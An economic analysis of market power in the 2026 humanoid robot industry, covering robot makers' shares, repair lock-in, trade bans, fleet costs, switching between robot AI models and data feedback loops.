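AgiBot's sales hardly fell, but the rest of the market grew. AgiBot's third-quarter share works out to about 4,600 robots, against an average of 4,850 a quarter in the first half. UBTech, a maker in Shenzhen, sold about 3,200 robots in the third quarter, up from roughly 1,000 in the whole first half, and its share rose from 4.4% to 19.8%. Leju, fifth in the first half, lost its place in the top five to Booster Robotics.

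A leader's market power depends on how fast its smaller rivals can expand. Under the formula for a leader with smaller rivals, a firm with a 43% share and a demand elasticity of 1.5 has a Lerner index of 0.21 if its rivals can hardly expand (a supply elasticity η of 1) and 0.03 if they can expand fast (an η of 20). A rival that multiplies its quarterly output by six looks much more like the second case.

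The top five makers' combined share barely moved, however, from 86% to 85%. Size may matter even if the largest firms keep changing rank. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) also reports that the growth came mainly from new customers in parks, shops and public venues. A university that has written two years of software for Unitree's G1 is unlikely to switch to UBTech because a theme park chose it. Counterpoint credits the continued lead of the G1 and AgiBot's X series among small humanoids to mature programming tools and a stock of ready-made content. So a maker can have some hold over its existing users while still competing for new ones.

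### Is the profit in the hardware or "the brain"?

Dermot McGrath, the founder of a Shanghai technology consultancy, thinks hardware is the wrong place to look for profit. In The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026), which draws on Reuters interviews with Chinese robotics firms, he says makers caught in a price war now expect to profit from "the brain", meaning the robot model.

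The average price of a humanoid robot fell from about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later, according to IDC. Part of that drop may come from a shift towards smaller, cheaper machines, which would lower the average even if no single price changed. Unitree's cheapest humanoid starts at $4,900, whereas UBTech took in about 641,000 yuan (roughly $95,000) for each full-size robot it sold in the first half, services included.

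But Unitree's accounts do not fit the claim. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts Unitree's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at 1,817 million yuan, up 56%, and its net profit at 387 million yuan, up 271%. Net profit was therefore 21% of revenue, up from about 9% a year earlier. Costs must have fallen faster than prices, unless one-off items distort the comparison. Net profit can also include government grants and interest on the cash from a share sale, so the margin on the robots may be lower. Even so, few makers of physical products do as well. HP's operating margin, for example, was 4.0% in 2005.

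Unitree's customers help to explain this. They are mostly laboratories, schools and entertainers with small fleets, and they want a cheap, sturdy body that they can program themselves. They do not need Unitree to supply a model that can stack shelves, but factories need to get such a model from somebody, and McGrath's prediction is about factories. It could still come true as robots move from the laboratory into ordinary jobs, but in 2026 the profit was in robot bodies, and Physical Intelligence, a leading seller of AI models for robots, had yet to earn any revenue.

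AgiBot's position is less clear. Its co-founder Peng Zhihui announced first-half revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025, but the company could still be making a large loss.

New firms could compete Unitree's margin away. China has more than 140 humanoid makers by one count and more than 200 by another. Chinese companies working on AI for robots raised 93.5 billion yuan ($14.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, about 19 times what the world spent on humanoids in the same months. With that much funding, firms can sell many robots below cost. But monthly investment fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October. If that continues, the profitable makers will have fewer rivals.

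### Cheap factories and scarce parts

A maker that builds more robots learns to build them for less. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed for an aircraft fell by about a fifth each time total output doubled. Suppose robot costs fall by 15% with each doubling. A maker that has built 20,000 robots is four doublings ahead of a newcomer that has built 1,250, so its cost per robot is 0.85⁴, or 52%, of the newcomer's.

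That advantage shrinks unless the leader keeps growing as fast as its rival. If the leader reaches 80,000 robots while the newcomer reaches 20,000, the gap narrows to two doublings, and the leader's cost is 72% of the newcomer's. Much of the learning also happens at parts suppliers, which sell to everyone.

Parts can be a stronger barrier, but the power often belongs to their suppliers rather than to robot makers. The motors in a humanoid's joints use magnets containing rare-earth metals, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply of the strongest type. When China began requiring export licences for some of these magnets in April 2025, Elon Musk said the rule had affected work on Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. Harmonic Drive has similar power in precision gears, a market it dominates. A shortage of magnets or gears raises a robot maker's costs, so it helps the maker only if it hurts rivals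 more.

Chinese makers may soon be in that position. From 29 December 2026, China will require licences to export legged and wheeled robots above certain weights (65 to 80 kilograms), complete robot joints and a range of robot software (Modern Robotics & A.I., *China to require export licences for big legged robots*, 2026). A joint, or actuator, combines a motor, gears and sensors, and a humanoid needs dozens of them. The official reason is that the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal (闫, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*, 2026). A maker in Shanghai will be able to buy Chinese joints freely while a competitor in Texas waits for a licence. Small humanoids are below the weight limit, but Unitree's shares still fell on the news (Stan, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*, 2026).

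### Customers who already own the machine

Robot makers have their strongest claim to lasting power over customers who have already bought their robots. Suppose Agility raised its yearly fee for software and maintenance from $36,000 to $60,000. A customer with four years left on a Digit would pay $96,000 more, but would still be better off keeping the robot than replacing it with another $200,000 machine. New customers could go elsewhere. By Sankar's figures, Agility makes about $160,000 on each Digit it sells, counting five years of fees, so the increase is profitable as long as Agility loses fewer than six new sales for every ten existing customers. A young company with few existing customers and many prospective ones has little reason to raise its fees this way, but the incentive grows as the market matures.

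The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992). Kodak sold photocopiers and microfilm equipment, and independent firms began repairing these machines, often for less than Kodak charged. In the mid-1980s Kodak stopped selling parts to those firms. The independents sued for monopolization and for tying, which means selling one product (here, parts) only to customers who also buy another (repairs) or agree not to buy it from a rival.

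Kodak replied that it could not have power over parts and repairs because it faced strong competition in copiers, and buyers who noticed expensive service would choose another brand. The court refused, by six votes to three, to accept this without a trial. It reasoned that buyers may not be able to work out the lifetime cost of a machine in advance, and owners may find it too expensive to switch. Justice Scalia wrote in dissent that nearly every maker of a durable product has this kind of hold over its parts, and that it does not amount to the power antitrust law is meant to police. The independents later won $71.8 million from a jury and an order requiring Kodak to sell them parts, though an appeals court sent part of the damages back for retrial.

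Lower courts have since made such cases harder to win. A 2023 appeals-court ruling in a case against Apple requires a plaintiff who wants to treat one brand's repairs or add-ons as a separate market to show that buyers did not generally know about the restriction when they bought the main product. The plaintiff must also prove that lifetime costs were hard to estimate, that switching is expensive, and that ordinary evidence about substitutes supports such a narrow market. A robot maker that states its restrictions clearly in the sales contract is therefore fairly safe under this test, even if the customer has no alternative afterwards.

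Intuitive Surgical benefited from that rule. Its da Vinci robots use detachable instruments with a chip that counts how many times a hospital has used them, and the robot rejects an instrument that has reached its limit. Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), a repair company, offered to have the counters reset so that hospitals could keep using the instruments. Intuitive's contracts forbade this, and the company said the limits protected patients. SIS sued, and in January 2025 a federal judge in California ended the trial before the jury could decide, because SIS had not proved that da Vinci instruments were a separate market. SIS appealed. Hospitals also brought a class action, and two other refurbishers, Restore Robotics and Rebotix, sued in Florida and settled.

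Instruments, service and leases brought in 84% of Intuitive's $8.35 billion in revenue in 2024. A hospital that wants to switch to a competitor has to buy another robot and retrain its surgeons. Intuitive is the clearest example of a robot maker with lasting power, but it also writes the robot's software, so the hardware alone does not explain its success.

Deere, the American tractor maker, controls repairs through software. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two states sued, alleging that only Deere's authorized dealers could get the full version of the program that diagnoses faults and completes certain repairs, while farmers and independent mechanics got a weaker one. The main claim is monopolization, so the government must prove that Deere has monopoly power in a defined repair market and that it kept this power by shutting out rivals rather than by doing better work.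 In June 2025 the judge refused Deere's request to decide the case in its favour on the written claims alone. In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate class action by farmers and to make repair tools available to them for ten years. That settlement did not end the FTC's case.

Fleet owners are better off negotiating repair terms before they buy. A maker competing for the order gives up little by guaranteeing parts, diagnostic software and the right to use an independent mechanic. After the purchase, owners may have to go to court to get them.

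### Drones and national-security bans

A hardware company can hold a lead for a decade, as DJI has in drones. DJI, based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest drone maker, and rivals with good brands have failed to displace it. 3D Robotics, an American firm that built on open-source flight software, gave up consumer drones in 2016, and the camera maker GoPro left the business in 2018. DJI designs the aircraft, camera and flight software together and makes them in large volumes, so, like Intuitive, it does more than make hardware.

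The most serious threat to DJI has come from the US government. In October 2022 the Defense Department put it on a list of alleged Chinese military companies, which bars the department from contracting with it. DJI sued and lost in 2025. In August 2026 an appeals court told the lower court to reconsider, because its ruling had relied only on the unclassified evidence (闫, 2026, *DJI welcomes US court order to review its 'military company' designation*). But winning the case would not reopen the American market to DJI, because in December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before they can be sold in the United States, stopped approving new foreign-made drones, with some exceptions.

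On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged machines, saying they could disrupt supply chains, be used to spy on Americans or be taken over remotely. Shops can still sell models that are already approved, owners can keep using them, and the Department of War can exempt particular devices. Existing approvals are therefore an asset that new foreign competitors cannot get, but that advantage may not last. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FCC has separately proposed to stop imports of some "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already approved.

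The ban depends on where a robot comes from, regardless of who owns the company. According to LexBlog (2026), "foreign-produced" covers any robot that fails the Buy American test for a domestic product. That test generally requires assembly in the United States and, until 2029, American parts worth more than 65% of total component cost. An American maker that relies on Chinese joints may therefore need a licence from China to buy them and an exemption from the US government to sell the finished robot.

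The two governments' rules are splitting the world market into at least two. Chinese makers lose some sales, but not many at present. The alliance estimates that about 30% of Chinese humanoids went abroad in 2025 and that 30% of those went to North America, or roughly 9% of the total. Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li said in ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) that the ban protects American developers from price competition without materially slowing China.

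American fleet owners will probably pay for that protection. An owner that can no longer threaten to buy the next Chinese model has less leverage with American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI, which each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025. It can therefore expect a smaller share of the profit.

### What is left for the owner of a fleet

Repairs and trade barriers can give a maker power over its customers. A firm that only buys robots and rents them out lacks these sources of power and is itself one of the maker's customers. The maker may also compete with it for rentals. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* names the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot among the main contributors to robot rental in China.

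An ordinary return for such a firm is easy to calculate. The yearly cost of holding a robot is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the robot loses value:

Yearly cost = P × (r + d)

Owning a $30,000 robot costs $15,000 a year if the interest rate is 10% and the robot loses 40% of its value a year, partly from wear and partly because next year's robots will be cheaper. That is $7.50 an hour if the robot works 2,000 hours a year. If competing fleet owners could charge $5 an hour more than this plus their running costs and the fee for the model, each robot would earn an extra $10,000 a year, a third of its price. New fleets would compete that extra away, or the sole provider of a good model would take it through its fee, leaving the owner with a 10% return.

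Owners can also misjudge the rate d. Suppose a firm pays $37,000 for a robot, expecting prices to hold, and a year later a competitor pays $30,000 for one. Over a working life of 6,000 hours, ignoring interest, the first firm's robot costs $6.17 an hour and the second firm's costs $5. Rents follow the current price of robots, so the early buyer bears the loss.

Larger fleets have somewhat lower costs. Suppose each robot is out of service 5% of the time. A fleet of 20 needs three spares, or 15% extra, to have enough working robots on about 98% of days. A fleet of 500 needs about 36, or 7%. At $7.50 per robot per hour, the larger fleet saves around 60 cents an hour on each robot. Technicians also drive less when customers are close together. The distance between neighbouring sites falls with the square root of their number, so four times as many sites in a city halves the drive. If a repair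 takes an hour, a technician costs $50 an hour and the drive shrinks from 30 minutes to 7.5, the cost of a visit falls from $75 to about $56. With one visit per robot a month, that saves another 11 cents per robot per hour.

Under these assumptions, a dense fleet earns about 70 cents an hour more than a small one, or $1,400 a year on a $30,000 robot. This adds nearly five percentage points to the robot's annual return, a useful gain that still leaves room for a second or third large fleet in the same city. Remote operators, charging docks and emergency call-outs would increase the gain. Data from the robots could also increase it, if the owner has the right to keep and use them.

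The need for capital keeps newcomers out only where lenders are wary. A bank that can resell a repossessed robot will lend to a newcomer as readily as to an established firm, but few banks know what a three-year-old humanoid will be worth. That uncertainty favours firms with cash for now, but it should matter less as a second-hand market develops.

Permits can give a fleet owner more lasting power than owning the robots does, if the authorities limit how many they issue. New York City did so for yellow taxis, and the medallion each cab needed sold for more than $1 million in 2014. Within a few years the price was below $200,000, because Uber drivers could offer much the same ride without a medallion. An exclusive contract to run the robots in a hospital or an airport also keeps rivals out, but the hospital or airport can make firms bid for it and so keep most of the profit.

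## Does owning the model give lasting power?

A competitor can match a robot fleet by buying the same machines, but to match a robot model it has to train its own and pay for most of the training before its first sale. The provider can then copy the model to another thousand robots for little more than the cost of the computing they use. Industries with costs like these tend to end up with few sellers.

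Suppose a provider spends $200 million a year on training, and an hour of robot work costs 20 cents in computing. If the model runs 50,000 robots for 2,000 hours a year each, the provider must charge $2.20 an hour to cover its costs. A competitor with the same training budget and only 5,000 robots must charge $20.20.

### A forecast from 2023

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) gave the first full version of this argument for AI models in general. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, while each answer costs very little. One model can plan a holiday and check code, so a firm that serves many industries spreads its training costs further than a specialist can. Newcomers also need computing power, data and experienced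 engineers, all of which are scarce.

They concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. In practice they expected a few firms at the frontier and intense competition among weaker models, which need fewer chips and more common skills.

That forecast has held up well. It named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as makers of the most capable models, and those three still make the strongest public ones in late 2026. None has driven out the other two. Competition behind them is active, and the Japanese news site that published らぼまる's *Multiverse Computing、Ash公開 エッジPC動作、推論高速化* (2026) listed three new open models on 4 December 2026 alone.

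The argument fits robot models less well, because a small one can be cheap to train. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, trained theirs in about ten hours on 64 Google chips, which would cost under $2,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. They started from a published model that could already process images and text, and used public robot recordings. The figure leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the cost of the starting model, but it suggests that computing costs do not yet keep newcomers out.

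People and recordings cost more than chips. Spirit AI, a Beijing developer, has around 1,000 contractors who wear sensors at home or in factories to record their movements, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026). Recordings may therefore be a stronger barrier to competition than chips, if rivals cannot get similar recordings.

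### What the providers offer

Google DeepMind offers the most valuable part of its system only to selected customers. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced three models in July. The action model turns images and instructions into movement, a smaller version runs on the robot without an internet connection, and a planning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 breaks a job into steps and tracks progress. Any developer can use the planning model, but only early-access partners get the other two. In November the company released a better action model, again only to partners (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Parada, who runs the robotics team, told The Next Web that the aim is an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot" (*Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*).

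Physical Intelligence and Skild AI, both American companies, each develop a model for any maker's robots. Physical Intelligence sells a hosted service and has published the weights of earlier models. ABI Research's *Backflipping Robots and the Fevered Dream of Generalist Robotics* put Physical Intelligence's valuation in early 2026 at $5.6 billion and Skild AI's at $4.5 billion. By October, investors were discussing a valuation of $20 billion for Physical Intelligence.

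Nvidia gives robot models away. It unveiled GR00T 2 at the start of December and has also released a small navigation model with instructions for tuning it, AIAIAI.FYI reports. According to ABI Research, Yaskawa, FANUC, ABB and KUKA, which long kept their systems closed, are working with Nvidia to add AI models to their robot controllers.

Some Chinese developers run their models on their own robots. Spirit AI has raised more than $670 million since 2024 and is valued at 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion). It has tens of its own wheeled humanoids working for the battery maker CATL and the retailer JD.com.

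Chinese firms working on AI for robots raised 93.5 billion yuan in 322 deals in the first half of 2026, five times the total of a year earlier, according to The Business Times. The average deal was 290 million yuan, or about $44 million. The money increasingly goes to specialist model developers as well as to robot makers. American investors also showed a preference for model developers early in the year, when Physical Intelligence was worth more than twice as much as either Agility or Unitree, although both of those robot makers had paying customers.

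These valuations make sense if a few providers will one day earn large profits from everyone's robots. ABI Research thinks the valuations are too high for what the products can do so far. The funding makes concentration less likely in the short run, because it pays for many competing models.

### Free models and new competitors

Outsiders can shrink a published model to run on a small onboard computer. Multiverse Computing did this with Physical Intelligence's π0.5. On such a computer, the shrunken version, Ash, needs about 2.9 gigabytes of memory and makes roughly four decisions a second, according to Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026). Small onboard computers are improving too. In *Nvidia doubles compute for entry-level edge robotics with Jetson Orin Nano 2*, Dotson (2026) reported in August on a successor to the type in Multiverse's test.

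Ash's higher benchmark score came mostly from extra training. Barlark reports that a full-size π0.5 with extra training scored 29.9%, almost the same as Ash. So Multiverse removed more than half of the model with no loss in the score, and the extra training improved the model without help from Physical Intelligence.

These results are encouraging for fleet owners but hardly decisive. They all come from simulations, and a robot that succeeds less than a third of the time gives its owner little bargaining power. Physical Intelligence could also stop publishing its model weights. Nvidia's free models seem more likely to remain available because they help it sell chips.

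More competitors are on the way. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers of general AI models, are hiring researchers to build models for robots, and their rivals Zhipu and MiniMax are also recruiting (凤凰网's *DeepSeek、Kimi同时出手，国产AI下一个大动作来了* (2026)). DeepSeek had already bought a small stake in Unitree. These companies have the chips and engineers that Vipra and Korinek considered scarce, but they lack robot recordings. Wang Peng, a researcher quoted in Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026), says they developed their models on cheap internet text and have yet to adapt to data that takes hardware and labour to collect. Moonshot's team is small, and some of its members work on robots only part-time. These efforts are still at the hiring stage, and competitive products may take years.

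General language models already do some of the planning. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in October that GPT-6 had brought a breakthrough in task planning and navigation. A planner gives instructions in ordinary language, such as "put the bracket in the third box", and leaves the movements to an action model. A fleet owner can therefore change planners without recording new movements, which makes it hard to charge much for a model that only plans.

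A planning model could still become a source of power if it coordinates more than one robot. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes its planning model passing work between an Apptronik humanoid and a pair of Franka arms. A planner that coordinated a warehouse's machines from five makers would be harder to remove than one that ran a single robot. The strongest planners also come from the few companies at the frontier of general AI, so fleet owners might avoid depending on a dominant robot model but end up depending on a dominant language model.

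Robot models also compete with conventional programming. ABI Research says that in most existing factory cells, a foundation model is only slightly more efficient than a conventional program, and that the firms that install robots do not want the added complexity. A factory will not pay much for a small gain. ABI Research expects faster adoption in warehouses, where the work is still highly manual, but warns that profit margins there are very thin.

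### How well does a model transfer to a new body?

A separate model provider can spread its costs over many makers' robots only if its model works on all of them without much extra effort. If adapting the model to each new robot took a year, each maker might as well train its own.

Zha and colleagues found that existing models rarely work on a new robot without further training, even if the only change is a different gripper or a camera mounted elsewhere on the wrist. They suspected that training on raw motor commands damages the general knowledge a model has learned from images and text. So they trained their model to describe movements in words, such as "move left 5 cm", and attached a smaller network to produce the motion. On three real robots that were absent from its training, the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts on average without fine-tuning, about twice the rate of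 the best earlier models. When they fine-tuned it for a new body, it matched earlier results with as little as 40% of the data.

In *SkelWAM*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in simulation. They trained a model on 447 demonstrations of ten tasks by one robot arm, the Franka Panda, then tested it on ten different arms. Each arm attempted each task ten times, for 1,000 attempts in total. The model represents every arm as a simple skeleton, and a separate program for each arm converts the skeleton's movements into motor commands.

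| Model | Average success on ten unfamiliar arms |
|---|---|
| SkelWAM | 43.3% |
| RoVi-Aug, the best of the others | 7.1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.3% |
| π0.5 | 0.1% |

The comparison somewhat favors SkelWAM, because the models differed in their earlier training and SkelWAM's developers designed the benchmark. SkelWAM succeeded 62% of the time on the UR10e but 13% on the UR5e, a smaller arm from the same manufacturer, so a fleet owner couldn't safely assume that a model that works on one arm will work on a smaller one.

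Part of the problem is that a new hand looks unfamiliar to the model. *Cloak* (2026) describes a model that works with the hand hidden from its camera images. This model did better than earlier ones on three new grippers and hands, including one with fingers.

Fine-tuning closes much of the gap, though how much depends on the model. *LM-X* (2026) reports a test of three models on seven tasks, using four real robot bodies and 20 attempts per task. Each model was fine-tuned on the same additional recordings. The LM-X model averaged 73.5%, an Nvidia GR00T model 50.7% and π0.5 36.4%. LM-X's own developers ran the test, so the ranking needs confirmation. But they were able to fine-tune three competing models on one set of recordings, which matters to a robot owner who wants to switch models.

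The result closest to commercial use comes from Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where an Apptronik humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2.5 picked loose metal brackets out of a container and sorted them with 96% success (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). Apptronik's chief executive said that only a few weeks of further training markedly improved the model's performance, and that performance dropped little when the robot moved to the real production line. But according to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), Google did not publish the number of attempts or the robot's speed. If the robot handled a bracket every 30 seconds, a 4% failure rate would mean about five failures an hour.

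Better transfer would let a provider sell to more robot makers, but it would also make it easier for them to switch to a competitor's model, so it would not clearly increase the provider's power. A provider gains most if its own model transfers well and the others do not. Zha and colleagues have published their code and trained model, which makes such a lead harder to keep.

### What does it cost to change model?

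To change model, an owner with 20 two-armed robots that perform five tasks at one site would have to recalibrate the cameras and grippers, fine-tune and test the new model, have the installation's safety reviewed, and teach the staff how the new model tends to fail. The table gives rough prices for this work. The figure of 200 recordings per task comes from Parada, who says that adapting Google's onboard model to a new two-armed body typically takes fewer than that. The figure of four weeks of engineering is consistent with the Mercedes trial. The other figures are assumptions.

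| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 4 hours a robot at $50 an hour | $4,000 |
| New recordings | 200 for each task, 3 minutes each, at $50 an hour | $2,500 |
| Fine-tuning and testing | Two engineers for four weeks at $100 an hour | $32,000 |
| Safety review | One outside consultant | $30,000 |
| Staff training | 30 people for 8 hours at $30 an hour | $7,200 |
| Lost output | All robots at half speed for 80 hours, each worth $25 an hour at full speed | $20,000 |
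| Total | | $95,700 |

If the robots were rented Digits, this would equal about 17 days' rent. Spread over three years at 2,000 hours a year per robot, it comes to 80 cents an hour. A provider could charge roughly 80 cents an hour more than an equally good competitor before the owner gained by switching, and less if the competitor offered to pay for part of the move.

Recordings, fine-tuning and the safety review account for $64,500 of the total and cost about the same for two robots as for a thousand doing identical work. Changing model would cost the equivalent of $5.64 an hour for an owner with two robots and 27 cents for an owner with a thousand. Small owners are therefore much easier to lock in, unless a deployment company does the work once and reuses it for many similar customers. A large owner whose robots do different jobs at every site would save little from its size.

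The safety review is the hardest item to estimate. Robot models are black boxes, as ABI Research points out, so nobody can list in advance everything one might do. Robot suppliers deal with this partly by restricting how far the arms and hands can move. Spirit AI's robots also brake automatically if they meet too much resistance. If such protections work independently of the model, the owner can keep them when the model changes, and the review is fairly simple. If the robot relies on the model to detect people nearby, a new model needs much more testing. Under the European Union's 2023 machinery regulation, a firm can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it makes a software change that the manufacturer didn't plan for and that adds a serious hazard.

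Staying with the same provider has costs too. Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 a little over three months after version 2. An owner that has to retest its robots for each major version already pays for some of the work in the table, so trying a competitor then adds less cost. While models improve this quickly, providers will struggle to keep customers through switching costs alone.

### Updates and withdrawn access

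A provider has more leverage if it can change or remove the model remotely. Vipra and Korinek warned that a provider can refuse access to any customer, and has a reason to once it starts competing with its customers. A provider that runs its own robots at factories, as Spirit AI does, would have that reason if it licensed its model to other fleet owners.

A model's owner can also give some companies access before others. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let a few chosen companies build on it. One was the payments firm Stripe, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. Google offers some of its action models only to partners, so it can likewise choose which robot makers get the newest version first.

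Suppose the provider ends access overnight, and the owner of the 20 robots needs four weeks to prepare a replacement. The owner loses $80,000 of output while the robots are idle, so the total cost of switching rises from $95,700 to $175,700. In a dispute over fees, a provider that can do this could demand nearly twice as much as one that has to give a month's notice. It would rarely want to carry out this threat, because it would lose the fee and alarm its other customers.

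Less drastic steps are more likely. A provider could leave one fleet owner on an old version, slow the owner's service at busy times or retire the version the owner's staff trained on. If the model is hosted, the owner may not be able to prove that the service got worse, because it has no copy of the earlier model to compare.

Running the model on the robot removes the risk of an overnight shutdown, provided that the software does not need regular permission from the provider to run. An owner can also ask for a notice period and the right to stay on a tested version for a year or two. Or it can prepare an open model as a spare, using the recordings it already has if its contracts allow that. For the 20 robots, the fine-tuning and safety review would cost about $62,000, plus the upkeep of a model that may never run. The owner could then switch in days and use the spare during negotiations.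 If the spare is good enough to earn money, the bargaining rule would give the owner a larger share of the profit.

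## Who gains from the data robots collect, and would a right to move it change that?

A fleet owner can prepare a spare model only if it has its robots' recordings and the right to use them. The same recordings may help the current provider stay ahead of its rivals. When a robot drops a box, for example, the provider can use the recording to improve its model. A better model wins more customers, whose robots produce more recordings, in a cycle called a data feedback loop.

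### Two kinds of learning

How much power the loop gives a provider depends on who benefits from the learning. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish across-user learning, where each customer's data improves the product for all customers, from within-user learning, where it improves the product only for that customer. Google Maps learns about traffic from every driver, while a smart thermostat learns one household's habits. A robot model does both. What it learns about gripping a slippery bag in one warehouse is useful in the next, but learning that one hospital's lift doors close early helps only that hospital.

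In the 2020 draft of their model, Hagiu and Wright let two firms compete on price in each period. Each firm's product has a basic value to customers, plus an amount that grows with the firm's past sales up to a limit. With across-user learning, the firm that wins one period wins every later one because its lead keeps growing, so the market tips towards one provider. Within-user learning raises switching costs for existing customers over time, but it does not tip the market because a new customer gets no benefit from the supplier's size.

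The leader's advantage has limits even when learning is pooled. If one provider's mature model is worth $22 an hour to a fleet owner and another's $21, the better provider can charge only $1 more. A newcomer with less data can also overtake the leader if it will eventually get more value from its data, since it can afford to subsidize early customers. In the policy article *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than standard ones, such as those of a telephone network.

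When both kinds of learning operate, a fleet owner that expects switching to be hard later has a reason to guess which provider most other owners will choose, because that provider's model will improve fastest. A provider could therefore win because buyers expect it to win, even if its model is no better than its rivals' today.

### When does a data lead decide a sale?

Suppose the failure rate falls with the square root of the amount of data:

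failure rate = k / √n

Suppose the failure rate is k/√n, where n is the hours of recordings and k is a constant. A rival with a quarter of the leader's data then fails twice as often. If the leader fails 2% of the time, the rival fails 4% of the time, a gap of 2 percentage points. Once both have collected 100 times as much data, the rates are 0.2% and 0.4%, and the gap is 0.2 points.

The value of that gap depends on what a failure costs. The table is calculated for a robot that handles 120 items an hour. A failure costs $1 if a worker paid $30 an hour needs two minutes to fix it, and perhaps $50 if it breaks something or stops a production line.

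| | 2% against 4% | 0.2% against 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra failures by the rival's robot | 2.4 an hour | 0.24 an hour |
| Cost of the gap at $1 a failure | $2.40 an hour | $0.24 an hour |
| Cost of the gap at $50 a failure | $120 an hour | $12 an hour |

In the job where failures are cheap, the later gap between the leader and the rival is too small to make an existing customer switch, since changing model costs a 20-robot owner about 80 cents an hour. It might still decide a first sale between two equally priced models. In the job where failures are expensive, neither robot is worth using at the early failure rates. Later, the leader's failures cost $12 an hour and the rival's cost $24, about the same as a warehouse worker. The leader's robot may then be worth buying while the rival's is not, so a small gap can decide the sale.

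The rival could also pay to catch up. If the leader starts with 10,000 hours of data and the rival with 2,500, recording the missing 7,500 hours at $50 an hour would cost $375,000. After both have collected 100 times as much, the gap is 750,000 hours and would cost $37.5 million to close. Spread over 50,000 robots each working 2,000 hours in a year, that is 37.5 cents an hour. The rival wouldn't spend that much in a year to save 24 cents an hour, so the leader could keep a small advantage for some time, but the rival would spend it to save $12 an hour. The leader can therefore keep a valuable lead only if the data behind it can't simply be bought.

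### What the measurements show

Robots are still far from failure rates of 0.2% on most jobs. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recordings of people steering nine types of two-armed robot. Success on 25 test tasks rose steadily as they increased the recordings from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. They fine-tuned their best model and three others on 130 recordings per task and compared them on four robots across 100 varied tasks. The new model completed 16.87% of its attempts, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 13.00% and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 completed 7.31%.

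GR00T scored 14.29% on the Galaxea R1Pro robot, about twice its average, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the large amount of data from that robot in the model's earlier training. A maker with many robots in use may therefore have an advantage in models for its own machines, even if it has less data overall than an independent provider.

More data also helped in other tests, but the gains followed different curves. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026), each doubling of the training data raised success on five real tasks under unfamiliar conditions by about the same number of percentage points. If that pattern holds, a rival that always has a quarter of the leader's data would stay the same number of points behind as both collect more, until the leader approaches 100%. A data lead would then last longer than in the square-root example.

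It is too early to say which pattern will hold. The survey *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) cites Sartor and Thompson, who analyzed 327 papers and found that robot performance generally improves as a power law in data, the same family of curves as the square-root rule. The survey adds that tests of real robots use only tens or hundreds of attempts, so the exponents are very uncertain. For example, a robot that succeeds in three of 15 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 4% to 48%.

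Counting hours can also mislead, because some hours of data are more useful than others. Ten robots working 2,000 hours a year produce as many hours as Wu and colleagues' whole training set, and a medium-sized fleet of about 135 would match in a year the 270,000 hours that the developer Generalist AI reports using. But a model learns little about other objects from a robot that moves the same crates all year. An earlier experiment cited in *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that success in new places and with new objects depends on how many different places and objects appear in the training data. A provider with robots in 1,000 buildings therefore has varied data that the owner of one large warehouse can't easily collect.

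*The Curse of Precision* also argues that this kind of breadth is largely separate from physical precision, which depends on data from handling objects. A model trained on data from 1,000 kitchens may still be bad at fitting a connector into a socket. A customer with a delicate job may need recordings of that job, which are worth most to the customer and its competitors.

### Human video and simulation

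Developers can buy some of the data that a fleet would otherwise supply. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that a real robot's dexterity improved consistently as its training video, filmed from the point of view of people using their hands, increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Spirit AI's roughly 1,000 contractors could record 20,000 hours by filming for 20 hours each. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) found that a robot was more successful, and better at unfamiliar tasks, when its model had also been trained on videos of everyday activity.

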